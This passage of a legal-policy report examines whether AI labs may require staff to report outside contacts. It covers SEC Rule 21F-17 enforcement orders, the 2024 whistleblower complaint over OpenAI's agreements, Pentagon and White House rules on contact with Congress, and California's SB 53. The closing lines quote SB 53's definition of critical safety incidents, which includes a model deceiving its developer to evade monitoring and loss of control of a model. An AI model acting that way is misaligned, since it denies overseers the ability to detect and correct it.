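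Agencies also omit the statement from documents that clearly need it. The NSA couldn't give its inspector general a list of its nondisclosure agreements. Investigators found five. Four didn't mention whistleblower protections, and the fifth lacked the current wording. Another five documents implied a duty of silence without using the word "nondisclosure", and they also lacked the statement. The inspector general's office had warned the NSA about possible problems before, but the agency hadn't made the necessary changes. This time it agreed to fix its agreements and make a named official responsible. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Use of Anti-gag Clauses* had found similar failures at the nuclear regulator.

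These omissions matter more if agencies ask more people to sign. Government Executive's *Watchdog* (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration is considering a standard nondisclosure agreement for the whole government, and that members of both parties have criticised the proposal. Protect Democracy (2026), a non-profit that opposes it, argues that employees would censor themselves rather than risk breaking the agreement.

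### The Pentagon memo and the contractor order

In October 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, told Pentagon staff to route their dealings with Congress through one central office. Agencies and military branches had previously managed their own, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Hegseth changes policy on how Pentagon officials communicate with Congress* (2025). The memo, issued by the Department of War (2025), the administration's name for the Defense Department, requires prior approval for all interactions with Congress or state elected officials in an official capacity. A Pentagon spokesman called this a "pragmatic step" to make communication with Congress more accurate and responsive.

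The memo exempts the inspector general's office and preserves employees' legal rights and obligations "related to communications to Congress or whistleblower protections". An analyst who writes privately to a senator about a dangerous weapons fault therefore doesn't need approval. But the analyst knows about the fault only through work, and might not be sure that the letter counts as private. News coverage could add to the doubt. The opening line of Axios' *Hegseth* (2025) reported that staff needed approval before sharing "any information with Congress", without mentioning official capacity.

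The table compares the memo with the two intelligence directives.

| Rule | Contacts covered | What staff must do | Wording on whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAD 3 | Foreign nationals, depending on the relationship; media seeking protected information | Report the contact | None |
| ICD 119 | Media, on any intelligence-related matter | Get permission; report unplanned contacts | Refers staff to protected channels |
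| Pentagon memo | Congress and state elected officials, in an official capacity | Get permission | Preserves existing legal rights |

Two days after the first memo, the Pentagon ordered a working group to refine the guidance. A Pentagon memo of 30 September had already changed how inspectors general handle complaints. Investigators must now send the subject of a complaint written updates every 14 days, including their next steps, according to a letter to Hegseth from House Oversight Democrats. These updates could help a manager work out who complained, which makes the inspector general a less safe alternative to Congress.

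In November 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that imposed a related duty on private companies with federal contracts. They must notify the White House when Congress asks about their government work, and follow instructions on what to withhold. According to *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* (Will, 2026), companies that don't comply could lose their contracts or be barred from new ones. *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (Higham, 2026) noted that the order came weeks before Democrats were due to take control of both chambers of Congress.

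Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, called the order "clearly unconstitutional". She also argued that whistleblower law wouldn't help the companies. It protects people from reprisal for disclosing misconduct to Congress, but it doesn't stop the government from cancelling a company's contract for answering a congressional request.

The order puts the duty to report on the company, but it could still affect engineers at an AI lab with federal contracts. The lab can't tell the White House about congressional requests it doesn't know of, so it has a new reason to make staff report contact with congressional aides. If an aide privately asked an engineer about the lab's government work, a cautious lab might treat the question as a congressional request and report it to the White House.

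### What carries over to AI labs

A lab could reasonably copy the limits in SEAD 3, the government's main reporting directive. Foreign intelligence services have pursued the government's secrets for decades, yet the directive doesn't require cleared employees to report casual contact with foreigners or private calls to American officials. A lab that wanted its staff to report such calls would need a better reason than the general threat of espionage.

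The legal basis for the government's rules does not apply to AI labs. Clearance holders accept reporting duties in return for access to classified information. Executive Order 13526, which SEAD 3 uses to define classified information, forbids officials to classify something in order to hide a violation of law. A company, by contrast, can label almost anything confidential, including evidence of its own misconduct.

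A lab that copied SEAD 3 word for word would also copy its lack of a savings clause. For federal employees, 5 USC 7211 and the required statement in nondisclosure agreements fill some of that gap, but neither governs a private company's policies for its own staff. The lab's engineers would have similar protection only if the company wrote it into the rule or another law provided it, as the SEC's Rule 21F-17 does for reports to SEC staff about possible securities violations.

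## The SEC rule against impeding whistleblowers

Rule 21F-17 is the federal rule most likely to make a broad contact-reporting policy at an AI lab unlawful. The SEC adopted it in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law that also created cash awards for people who report securities violations. The rule protects only communication with the SEC. The SEC has used it against companies that required employees to give notice of a contact, as well as those that required permission.

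### What the rule forbids

Paragraph (a) of *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* (eCFR) prohibits "any action to impede" someone from "communicating directly" with the agency's staff about a "possible" breach of securities law. Such actions include "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement". The rule makes an exception for some agreements that protect information from a lawyer's work for a client, so a lab's in-house lawyers may have less freedom than its engineers to talk to SEC staff.

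The rule's phrase "no person" covers individuals as well as companies and is not limited to employers. In 2017 the SEC charged a broker who had required a customer to promise not to discuss a dispute with the agency as a condition of getting money back. Bishop, in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*, questions whether the SEC has authority over everyone the word "person" covers, but an AI company and its managers are well within the range of people the agency has already charged.

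"Any action" covers more than contracts. *Whistleblower Protections* (2024), guidance from the SEC's whistleblower office, lists codes of conduct, compliance manuals and training materials among the documents that can violate the rule. A contact-reporting policy on a lab's intranet could therefore violate it even if no employee signed anything. Conduct can also violate the rule. In 2022 the SEC charged a technology company's co-founder who had cut off an employee's access to company systems after the employee complained that the company was overstating its number of paying customers. HomeStreet violated the rule by questioning its staff, and a lab could likewise violate it by searching its contact log for whoever had called the SEC, even if the policy that produced the log was lawful.

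"Communicating directly" means that an employee can contact the SEC without going through a manager or the company's lawyers. Under paragraph (b), once an employee has contacted the SEC, its staff can talk to them without asking the company's lawyers for consent. The violation need only be "possible", so the employee doesn't have to prove it before reporting it.

According to SEC staff guidance, an attempt to impede someone can break the rule even if it fails, so the SEC doesn't have to show that an employee stayed silent. The commissioners who run the agency have neither approved nor disapproved the guidance, but they took the same approach in their orders.

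### Private companies

SEC rules can apply to an AI company even if its shares aren't publicly traded. Private companies sell securities to investment funds, and often to their own staff as shares or options, and federal law forbids fraud in those sales too.

In September 2023 the SEC charged Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska, under Rule 21F-17. NYU's *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company* reports that this was the SEC's first charge under the rule against a private company other than a broker or investment adviser. Between February 2020 and early March 2023, 22 former employees signed separation agreements with Monolith. The agreements let them take part in government investigations but, as quoted by JD Supra, gave them no right "to recover money damages" or other relief that an agency might award.

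The SEC (2023) found that this took away a financial incentive to come forward, and Monolith paid $225,000. Its agreements did not require employees to give notice or get approval, so the case matters to AI labs mainly because Monolith was privately held. A lab with no listed shares therefore cannot argue that the rule applies only to public companies. The rule was also one basis of the 2024 complaint over OpenAI's agreements.

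### The orders closest to contact reporting

The SEC brought its first case about restrictive wording in April 2015, against KBR, a Houston engineering firm. KBR had asked witnesses in some internal investigations, including ones about possible securities violations, to sign a confidentiality statement. The statement prohibited them from "discussing any particulars regarding this interview" without permission from the company's law department, and they could lose their jobs if they did. The SEC said in its order that it knew of no employee whom KBR had prevented from contacting the agency.

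The SEC (2015) nonetheless found that a blanket ban had a "potential chilling effect". KBR's statement had required permission, but the SEC's enforcement director described it as imposing "pre-notification requirements", which suggests that the agency saw little difference between requiring permission and requiring notice. KBR changed the statement to say that employees needed no authorisation to report possible violations and did not have to tell the company that they had done so. According to Covington's *SEC Order May Impact Employee Confidentiality Obligations* (2015), the SEC cited the new wording with approval.

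BlueLinx, a building products distributor in Atlanta, used severance agreements that prohibited departing employees from sharing confidential information with anyone unless the law compelled them to. Even when the law did compel disclosure, some agreements required the employee to notify the company in writing or get written consent from its legal department, as Simpson Thacher's *SEC Brings Enforcement Action For Violation of Its Whistleblower Protection Provision* (2016) explains. None of the agreements made an exception for employees who volunteered information to the SEC.

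In a passage quoted by Posner (2016), the SEC found that BlueLinx "forced those employees to choose between identifying themselves to the company as whistleblowers" and possibly losing their severance pay. The SEC thus treated having to identify oneself as an impediment in itself. An engineer who must log a call to the SEC under a contact-reporting rule faces a similar choice, with a job at stake instead of severance pay.

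Guggenheim Securities, a New York brokerage, had a policy even more like a contact-reporting rule. From at least April 2016 to July 2020, its compliance manual said employees were "strictly prohibited from initiating contact with any Regulator" unless the legal or compliance department had approved it first. The ban applied to any subject, even an employee's own registration with the industry's regulator. Employees had to confirm each year that they had read the manual and would follow it, and the firm repeated the ban in its 2018 and 2019 compliance training.

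The ban seems to have grown out of ordinary compliance work. According to the SEC's order (2021), that part of the manual originally dealt with how employees should respond when a regulator contacted the firm. The SEC knew of no case in which the ban had silenced an employee or the firm had enforced it. It still called the violation wilful, which in this context required only that the firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule.

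Separation agreements at Activision Blizzard, a video game publisher, allowed former employees to make truthful statements in connection with a complaint to a government agency. They didn't need the company's permission, but they had to "notify the Company of a disclosure obligation or request within one business day". According to the SEC's *Activision Blizzard to Pay $35 Million for Failing to Maintain Disclosure Controls* (2023), this meant that former employees had to tell the company if SEC staff asked them for information. The SEC did not know of anyone the agreements had prevented from speaking to it.

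The penalties in the five cases were as follows.

| Company | What staff had to do | Penalty | Other matters the penalty covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBR (2015) | Get permission before discussing an internal investigation | $130,000 | None |
| BlueLinx (2016) | Give notice or get consent before disclosing confidential information | $265,000 | A clause giving up whistleblower awards |
| Guggenheim Securities (2021) | Get permission before contacting any regulator | $208,912 | None |
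| Activision Blizzard (2023) | Tell the company about requests for information from the SEC | $35 million | Failure to collect and assess complaints of workplace misconduct for disclosure to investors |
| Monolith Resources (2023) | Give up whistleblower awards | $225,000 | None |

The SEC didn't say how much of the $35 million was for Activision's notice clause, so the figure is a poor guide to what such a clause might cost a lab. The other four companies paid roughly what an AI company might pay one counterintelligence specialist for a year. Later penalties could be much larger, as when J.P. Morgan agreed in January 2024 to pay $18 million for violating the rule.

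All five companies settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no judge reviewed the agency's reasoning. The BlueLinx order, reproduced by Edmundson (2016) in *Whistleblowers*, states that its findings don't bind anyone else. The orders are good evidence of what the SEC has been willing to charge, but a lab that fought a case in court might persuade a judge to read the rule more narrowly.

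### Does a duty to give notice impede anyone?

A lab in that position would probably borrow its argument from Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner who dissented when the agency settled with Activision. In *The SEC Levels Up*, Peirce (2023) argued that a notice clause concerns what a former employee tells the company and does not stop that person from starting or continuing a conversation with the SEC. She also pointed out that the agreements expressly allowed people to communicate with the SEC, and thought that the two provisions together made the company's meaning clear.

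Peirce also objected to the SEC's reasoning. The order found that the clause "undermines the purpose" of the rule, which is to encourage people to report. But the rule forbids only actions that impede communication, not everything that might discourage a report. Peirce complained that the order never explained how the clause impeded communication.

That criticism of the Activision order is fair, but the BlueLinx order had supplied the missing explanation seven years earlier. People who must identify themselves to their employer before or after talking to a regulator have a reason not to talk. To impede usually means to hinder, so a rule can impede people without stopping them. Dodd-Frank also lets whistleblowers report to the SEC anonymously through a lawyer, but this helps little if an employee must report the same contact to the company.

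Peirce's argument is also weaker against a lab's contact-reporting rule than it was against Activision's clause. Activision's clause applied to former employees and covered requests they received. A general notice clause would apply to current employees, whom the lab can dismiss, and would cover calls they chose to make. A court might accept Peirce's reading of the Activision agreement and still find that such a rule impeded staff from contacting the SEC.

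### Four versions of a lab's rule

A lab that required staff to get permission before any outside contact would very probably violate Rule 21F-17, because Guggenheim's ban was narrower. The lab couldn't defend itself by pointing out that its policy never mentioned the SEC. BlueLinx's agreements had restricted disclosure to third parties in general, and the SEC objected that they didn't expressly exempt disclosure to the SEC. It also wouldn't help much if managers always gave permission, since Guggenheim had apparently never enforced its ban.

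The SEC's past practice suggests that a lab would also violate the rule if it instead required notice of all outside contacts, though a court might be harder to convince. The agency's guidance cites two further cases, including one from 2022 against the security company Brink's, to support the view that companies can't require people to give notice before they go to the SEC.

A lab might try to avoid the problem by asking for notice only after the contact, when it can no longer talk the employee out of it. None of the orders directly addresses such a rule. But under the wording that KBR adopted, employees don't have to tell the company after they make a disclosure, and Guggenheim's revised manual does the same for anyone who "intends to make or has made" one. The BlueLinx order's reasoning about identification also applies whether the company learns of the contact before or after it happens.

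A lab policy that requires employees to report only foreign contacts would ordinarily be lawful under Rule 21F-17, because it wouldn't cover a call to an SEC lawyer. The policy would cover a letter to the EU's AI Office or to a British financial regulator, but Rule 21F-17 doesn't protect those letters. It would also cover a conversation with a foreign friend about whether to call the SEC, which Rule 21F-17 probably doesn't protect either. Using the reports to try to identify who had gone to the SEC could still be a separate violation.

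The last version requires notice of all contacts but adds a savings clause. Whether this works depends on the clause's wording and the company's other documents. Activision's agreements said that nothing in them prevented former employees from communicating with government agencies, including the SEC, but the SEC found that the specific duty to give notice still broke the rule. A general promise that staff may talk to regulators leaves unclear whether they must report having done so.

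BlueLinx's savings clause let employees file a charge with the SEC "if applicable law requires that Employee be permitted to do so", which few people could judge without a lawyer. It also made them give up any whistleblower award. Monolith likewise limited departing employees' right to an award, despite assuring them that it wasn't limiting their rights.

Guggenheim's parent company had a good savings clause in its code of conduct, which also covered the brokerage's staff. The clause said that no company policy stopped them from reporting to a government agency "with or without prior notice to the Company". But the brokerage's own manual contained the ban and told employees to follow the more restrictive policy if the two differed, so the clause did not override the ban. A lab could easily make the same mistake if its legal department wrote the whistleblowing policy and its security department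 wrote the contact-reporting rule.

The SEC penalized these companies even though they later corrected the wording. SEC (2021) records that Guggenheim removed its ban only after SEC staff contacted it. The agency took the correction and the firm's cooperation into account but still censured and fined it. It also gave Monolith credit for telling former employees that they could accept awards. The SEC may have chosen not to pursue companies that fixed their policies before it noticed, but decisions not to bring a case rarely become public.

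### When a safety concern becomes a securities matter

Rule 21F-17 covers the engineer's call to the SEC lawyer but not the other four test contacts, which are with California's attorney general, a Senate aide, a reporter and an outside evaluator. Some companies adopted broader wording when they settled with the SEC. BlueLinx, for example, had to tell staff that they could give information to any federal, state or local agency without notifying the company. A lab could copy that wording, but the rule doesn't require it to.

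Many AI safety concerns also have nothing to do with securities law. For example, an employee may believe that a lab is training a dangerous model too quickly or that its safety tests are too easy.

A misleading statement to investors can change this. The SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. It also forbids leaving out a fact if that makes the rest of a statement misleading. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The SEC generally also has to show that the speaker acted knowingly or recklessly.

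A lab might tell investors in a funding round that it tests every model for its ability to help build biological weapons before releasing it, while an engineer there knows that managers skipped the tests for one model to meet a launch date. The skipped tests are a safety problem, and the false statement about them may be securities fraud, especially if the model brings in much of the lab's revenue or skipping the tests could lead to lawsuits. If the lab has told investors that an incident caused no damage outside its own systems, an engineer with logs showing otherwise also has evidence to take to the SEC.

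In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission, where a company says nothing on a subject, does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, though half-truths still do. A lab that never described its testing to investors may therefore face less legal risk than one that described it inaccurately, and its employees may have less to report. Courts also tend to treat vague statements, such as "we take safety seriously", as too general for investors to rely on.

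Listed companies can also face a claim that doesn't depend on a false statement, because they must have procedures for getting important information to the people who write their disclosures. The SEC found that Activision had failed in this duty because it didn't collect and analyse complaints of workplace misconduct, even though it had told investors that keeping skilled staff was a particular risk. By the same reasoning, a listed AI company that warned investors about safety incidents would need a way for its engineers' reports to reach its disclosure team.

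There is no evidence that the SEC has applied this theory to AI safety, and it may not want to. Peirce objected that the SEC never identified a misleading disclosure in the Activision order, and that the order's reasoning could extend to almost anything that affects a company's workforce. An engineer with evidence of a specific false statement would have a stronger case than one who could show only that managers had ignored safety reports.

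These limits matter more to an individual employee than to the lab writing the policy. The SEC can challenge the wording of a rule without identifying a specific call about a specific fraud, as it did with Guggenheim. So a lab needs to exempt contact with the SEC from its reporting rule even if its staff worry only about safety. If it exempted only calls about securities violations, the engineer would have to decide whether a safety incident might also be fraud before knowing whether to report the call.

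### Retaliation and *Digital Realty*

Rule 21F-17 prohibits companies from obstructing reports to the SEC, and other provisions protect people from punishment for making them. Under Dodd-Frank, an employee dismissed for reporting to the SEC can sue for reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that Dodd-Frank's anti-retaliation provisions protect only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, said it had fired him after he reported suspected securities violations to senior managers, but he hadn't reported them to the SEC.

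An engineer who raises a concern with managers first, as many companies prefer, could therefore lose this protection if the company dismisses them before they go to the SEC. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects some internal reports of fraud, but mainly at companies with listed shares, so employees of unlisted labs would usually need another source of protection.

A contact-reporting rule could also alert a lab to a whistleblower before Dodd-Frank protects them from retaliation. In 2020, after *Digital Realty*, the SEC changed its rules so that this protection applies only if the person gave the SEC information in writing before the retaliation. In the test case, the engineer telephones an SEC lawyer. If the engineer then logs the call as the lab's policy requires, the lab could learn of it and dismiss them before they have sent anything in writing. Rule 21F-17 would still cover the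 call, but only the SEC can bring a case under that rule, so the engineer would depend on the SEC deciding to act.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The SEC used the rule increasingly often until the start of 2025. Its list of actions over impeding whistleblowers contains five from 2023 and 12 from 2024, seven of which it announced on one day in September. The only entry for 2025 is a case against the investment firm Two Sigma, dated 16 January, four days before President Trump returned to office.

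The SEC last updated the list in April 2025, so it doesn't show whether the agency brought more cases later that year or in 2026. A gap of less than three months would mean little, since the list has no cases from 2020. The last documented cluster of cases came under the previous administration, and a lab can't assume either that the SEC has stopped bringing such cases or that it is still looking for them.

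Commissioners who share Peirce's view of what "impede" means may hesitate to penalise a lab for a notice clause that it has never enforced. But Rule 21F-17 was still in force in June 2026, and the SEC generally has five years from a violation to seek a civil penalty. If a lab adopted a notice clause in December 2026, commissioners appointed after the 2028 presidential election could still bring a case over it.

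## OpenAI's restrictive agreements and the 2024 complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, a letter became public in which lawyers for anonymous whistleblowers accused OpenAI of violating Rule 21F-17. They objected to several terms in the agreements OpenAI had its staff sign, including one that required staff to get the company's consent before making some disclosures to the government. The dispute had begun two months earlier, over the documents OpenAI gave to departing employees.

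### The exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, described the agreement OpenAI presented to departing employees. It contained a non-disparagement clause, which forbids someone to criticise a company even if the criticism is true. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Piper wrote that the ban lasted "for the rest of their lives" and that even acknowledging the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI they had already earned. Piper thought this equity was likely worth millions of dollars.

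OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". According to Business Insider, the wording had been standard since 2019, and executives including Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed separation agreements that contained it. Kwon apologised to staff and said the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier. Some departing employees had seven days to sign, and OpenAI resisted when at least two asked for more time.

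Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left without signing. Kokotajlo later estimated that the equity at stake would have made up at least 85% of the family's net worth. By refusing, Kokotajlo remained free to criticise OpenAI but not to reveal its secrets, because of separate confidentiality obligations accepted on joining the company.

Altman said OpenAI never cancelled any equity, but that is weak evidence that the threat did no harm. Kokotajlo expected to lose his equity, and others may have signed because they expected to lose theirs if they refused.

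Six days after the Vox report, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, "[r]egardless of whether" they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). If OpenAI kept that promise, Kokotajlo did not lose the equity. The company also said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and release people from existing ones. In a statement quoted by Quartz, it made an exception for mutual clauses, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee.

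Bloomberg reported that the release covered a majority of former employees. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Fallout* suspected that many prominent safety researchers had not received the message. Outsiders could not easily check this, because anyone still bound by the agreement could not say so.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo then helped organise an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), published on 4 June. Of its 13 signatories, 11 were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, as did two of the seven former employees. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

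The signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to deal with them. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help enough because those laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to stop using vested benefits to punish it. They also asked for a "verifiably anonymous" way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Finally, they asked companies to allow open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.

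Under the last principle, which went furthest, companies would promise not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should use it before going public.

A notice clause covering regulators or outside evaluators would defeat the second principle, since an employee can't stay anonymous while logging each contact. However, the signatories were thinking of contracts and dismissals rather than contact logs. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed, said the four principles grew out of the company's nondisclosure agreements and the firing of a colleague, Leopold Aschenbrenner, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024). OpenAI had reportedly fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for leaking.

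Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found the group's public allegations thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint, made to the *New York Times*, was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, but Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) later wrote to Altman that Microsoft had reversed its denial and that the tests had taken place in India before OpenAI's safety board approved the model. Platformer also recognised that the agreements might explain the lack of detail, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether people have little to report or aren't allowed to report it.

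### The allegations to the SEC

The whistleblowers' lawyers filed a formal complaint with the SEC, according to *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024). On 1 July they followed it with a letter urging the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, to investigate immediately. The complaint remains confidential. The *Washington Post* was the first to report on the letter, on 13 July. Whistleblowers had given a copy to Senator Chuck Grassley's office, which shared it with the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The letter refers to "one or more" whistleblowers, so the public doesn't know how many there were.

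Kohn's firm says it filed the first successful SEC case against a restrictive nondisclosure agreement in 2015, the year of the KBR order. Its press release, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), lists four violations that the letter attributes to OpenAI.

One allegation was that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. Telling the SEC that a company has misled its investors disparages the company, so a clause without an exception would seem to forbid it.

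OpenAI also allegedly required employees to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. Under such a rule, an engineer with a document showing that managers had lied to investors would have needed the company's permission to give it to the SEC. The SEC had penalised KBR and BlueLinx for similar requirements. It had also fined the investment firm D.E. Shaw $10 million in 2023 for banning disclosure of confidential information to third parties without exempting SEC whistleblowers, as Legal Dive noted.

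The lawyers also objected that employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential. An employee who thought their contract was illegal would therefore break it by showing it to a regulator.

The fourth alleged violation was a waiver of whistleblower awards. The SEC had penalised Monolith Resources, also a private company, over a similar term the year before.

The law firm's list omits the allegation closest to a contact-reporting rule. Nicodemus reported in *Employees accuse OpenAI of illegal NDAs blocking whistleblower rights* that the letter also accused OpenAI of requiring employees to notify it of communications with government regulators. The firm may have left this out because it overlapped with the consent requirement, since anyone who asks for permission also gives notice. Alternatively, the agreements may have contained a separate notice clause. The wording of such a clause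 would matter, because a duty to report a subpoena is much narrower than a duty to report every call to the SEC.

Public evidence supports some of these allegations better than others.

| Term | What the lawyers alleged | Other public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disparagement | No exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC | OpenAI confirmed that the clauses existed; whether they had an exception is unclear |
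| Company consent | Required before giving confidential information to federal authorities | None known |
| Secrecy about the agreements | Covered agreements that themselves broke securities law | Piper reported that acknowledging the exit agreement would break it |
| Waiver of awards | Employees gave up payments meant to encourage reporting | None known |
| Notice to the company | Required for communications with regulators | None known |

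The lawyers said they had given the SEC's whistleblower office "significant documentation", but those documents are not public. They may well prove everything in the letter. Until they are published, readers have only the word of lawyers arguing for their clients that the agreements contained the consent, award and notice terms.

The letter, as quoted by Legal Dive, was mainly about OpenAI's "prior" agreements, and it acknowledged that the company seemed to be changing them. The lawyers argued that even if new staff got better contracts, people who had signed the old ones might still think they had to stay silent. They said the SEC should therefore make OpenAI tell all past and current employees about the violations and their right to report. They also asked the agency to inspect every contract containing a nondisclosure agreement and to fine OpenAI for each improper one.

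Besides Rule 21F-17, the lawyers relied on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which they read as making every federal agency responsible for reducing the technology's risks. That would have given the SEC a reason to consider safety concerns unrelated to investors. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a similar complaint today would have to rely more on securities law.

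### OpenAI's replies to Congress

OpenAI first responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. In the statement quoted by Legal Dive, the company did not say whether its contracts had required employees to get its consent for disclosures, notify it of them, or waive whistleblower awards.

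On 22 July five senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements. The letter, published by Sen. Brian Schatz's office (2024), also asked the company to give up any power to punish critics by excluding them from tender offers, which are organised events where staff can sell their shares in a private company. Being excluded could hurt former employees almost as much as having their shares cancelled, because they may have no other practical way to sell them while the company is unlisted.

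Kwon replied on 31 July that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual, according to NDTV. According to passages quoted by Warren and Trahan, the company had told staff about the change in May and updated its documents in July. It had also opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" in March 2024 for concerns about safety or breaches of law and policy. Kwon wrote that the employee handbook made clear that staff could make disclosures to "any national, federal, state, or local government agency".

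The next day Grassley sent Altman three questions to answer by 15 August (Grassley, 2024). The first was whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions, and Grassley requested copies of the new agreements. The second was how many requests the company had received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had allowed each disclosure. The third was how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced in that time.

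In response, OpenAI's spokesperson repeated that staff could raise issues with any government agency. Altman said the company had voided both the non-disparagement terms and its unused right to cancel vested equity. Neither statement answered the second or third question. Grassley's staff had asked for the agreements in July but had not received them, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). No later formal reply to Grassley appears to be public.

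A week later Warren and Trahan asked which document would prevail if the handbook conflicted with an employment, severance or nondisclosure agreement. In the Guggenheim case, a savings clause in one document had not cancelled a ban in another. OpenAI's assurances about its handbook would likewise give employees little protection if a signed contract with a consent clause took priority.

### No known outcome at the SEC

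As of early December 2026, no SEC order or other outcome on OpenAI's agreements appears to be public. The agency would not confirm that it had received a complaint. This silence is hard to interpret because the SEC usually doesn't announce opening an investigation or closing one without charges. If the SEC treats signing an agreement as the violation, it generally has until spring 2029 to seek a penalty for an agreement signed in spring 2024.

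The SEC investigated OpenAI over a different matter after the board removed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid". SEC officials asked some senior OpenAI staff to preserve internal documents, according to a report carried by the American Bankruptcy Institute. That inquiry began before the whistleblowers' complaint, so it is not evidence that the SEC acted on the complaint. It does make the alleged consent requirement look more serious, since former employees might have known things that would help investigators.

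### How far the case applies to contact reporting

The OpenAI case sets no legal precedent without a finding by the SEC or a court, but it is useful for comparing the ways an employer can interfere with an employee's contact with a regulator. A non-disparagement clause restricts what a person may say, but the company learns nothing unless the person speaks. Under a consent or notice clause, the company learns who is talking to the regulator, but only a consent clause lets it refuse permission.

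The alleged consent requirement therefore resembles contact reporting much more closely than the exit agreements that made the news. If employees had to ask permission, OpenAI might have held a list of people who wanted to talk to the government, with the agency and subject for each. A contact log that covered regulators would contain most of the same information. If OpenAI had answered "none" to Grassley's second question, he could not have told whether employees had nothing to disclose or were afraid to ask.

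The two kinds of rule also have different purposes. OpenAI gave up its non-disparagement terms within a week, and seems to have lost little except protection from criticism. A lab that gave up contact reporting altogether might miss a foreign intelligence service's attempt to recruit one of its engineers. That risk is a good reason to keep a narrow rule, but it does little to defend logging calls to the SEC, because Rule 21F-17 has no exception for security.

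A bad notice clause would be harder to undo than a bad exit agreement. OpenAI could free former employees to speak by sending them a message. A lab that withdrew a notice clause would still have records of who had reported talking to whom, and staff would have to trust it to delete them or restrict access to them.

If a rule had covered all outside contacts in 2024, whistleblowers who were current employees would have had to log their dealings with the SEC and Grassley's office, and perhaps with their own lawyers. The four anonymous OpenAI employees who signed the open letter would have had to report their conversations about it with former colleagues, or break the rule. A rule limited to foreign contacts would have spared them most of this reporting. But Bengio and Hinton live in Canada, so an employee who wrote to either of them for support might have had to report it.

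Kwon's assurance about the handbook would not have solved the problem. The wording Warren and Trahan quoted allows employees to make disclosures to any government agency but does not address whether they must tell OpenAI. Similar wording had not saved Activision's notice clause. Of the five test contacts, the handbook's wording would cover the SEC lawyer and the California Attorney General's office. A Senate committee is not ordinarily called a government agency, and a reporter or an evaluator at METR certainly isn't one.

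## California's protections for frontier AI employees

Two parts of California's Labor Code may protect an engineer who calls the California Attorney General about a hidden safety incident. Section 1102.5 covers all employees and protects reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 added Sections 1107 to 1107.2, which took effect in January 2026. They cover fewer people but also protect some reports of danger when nobody has broken a law. Rule 21F-17 doesn't help this engineer, because it covers only communications with the SEC.

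Both parts forbid employers from adopting policies that prevent employees from disclosing information to certain recipients. Neither mentions a duty to report contacts, so whether a notice clause is legal in California depends largely on what it means to "prevent" a disclosure.

### Who can report, and what

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include theft of model weights that causes death, injury or property loss, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring.

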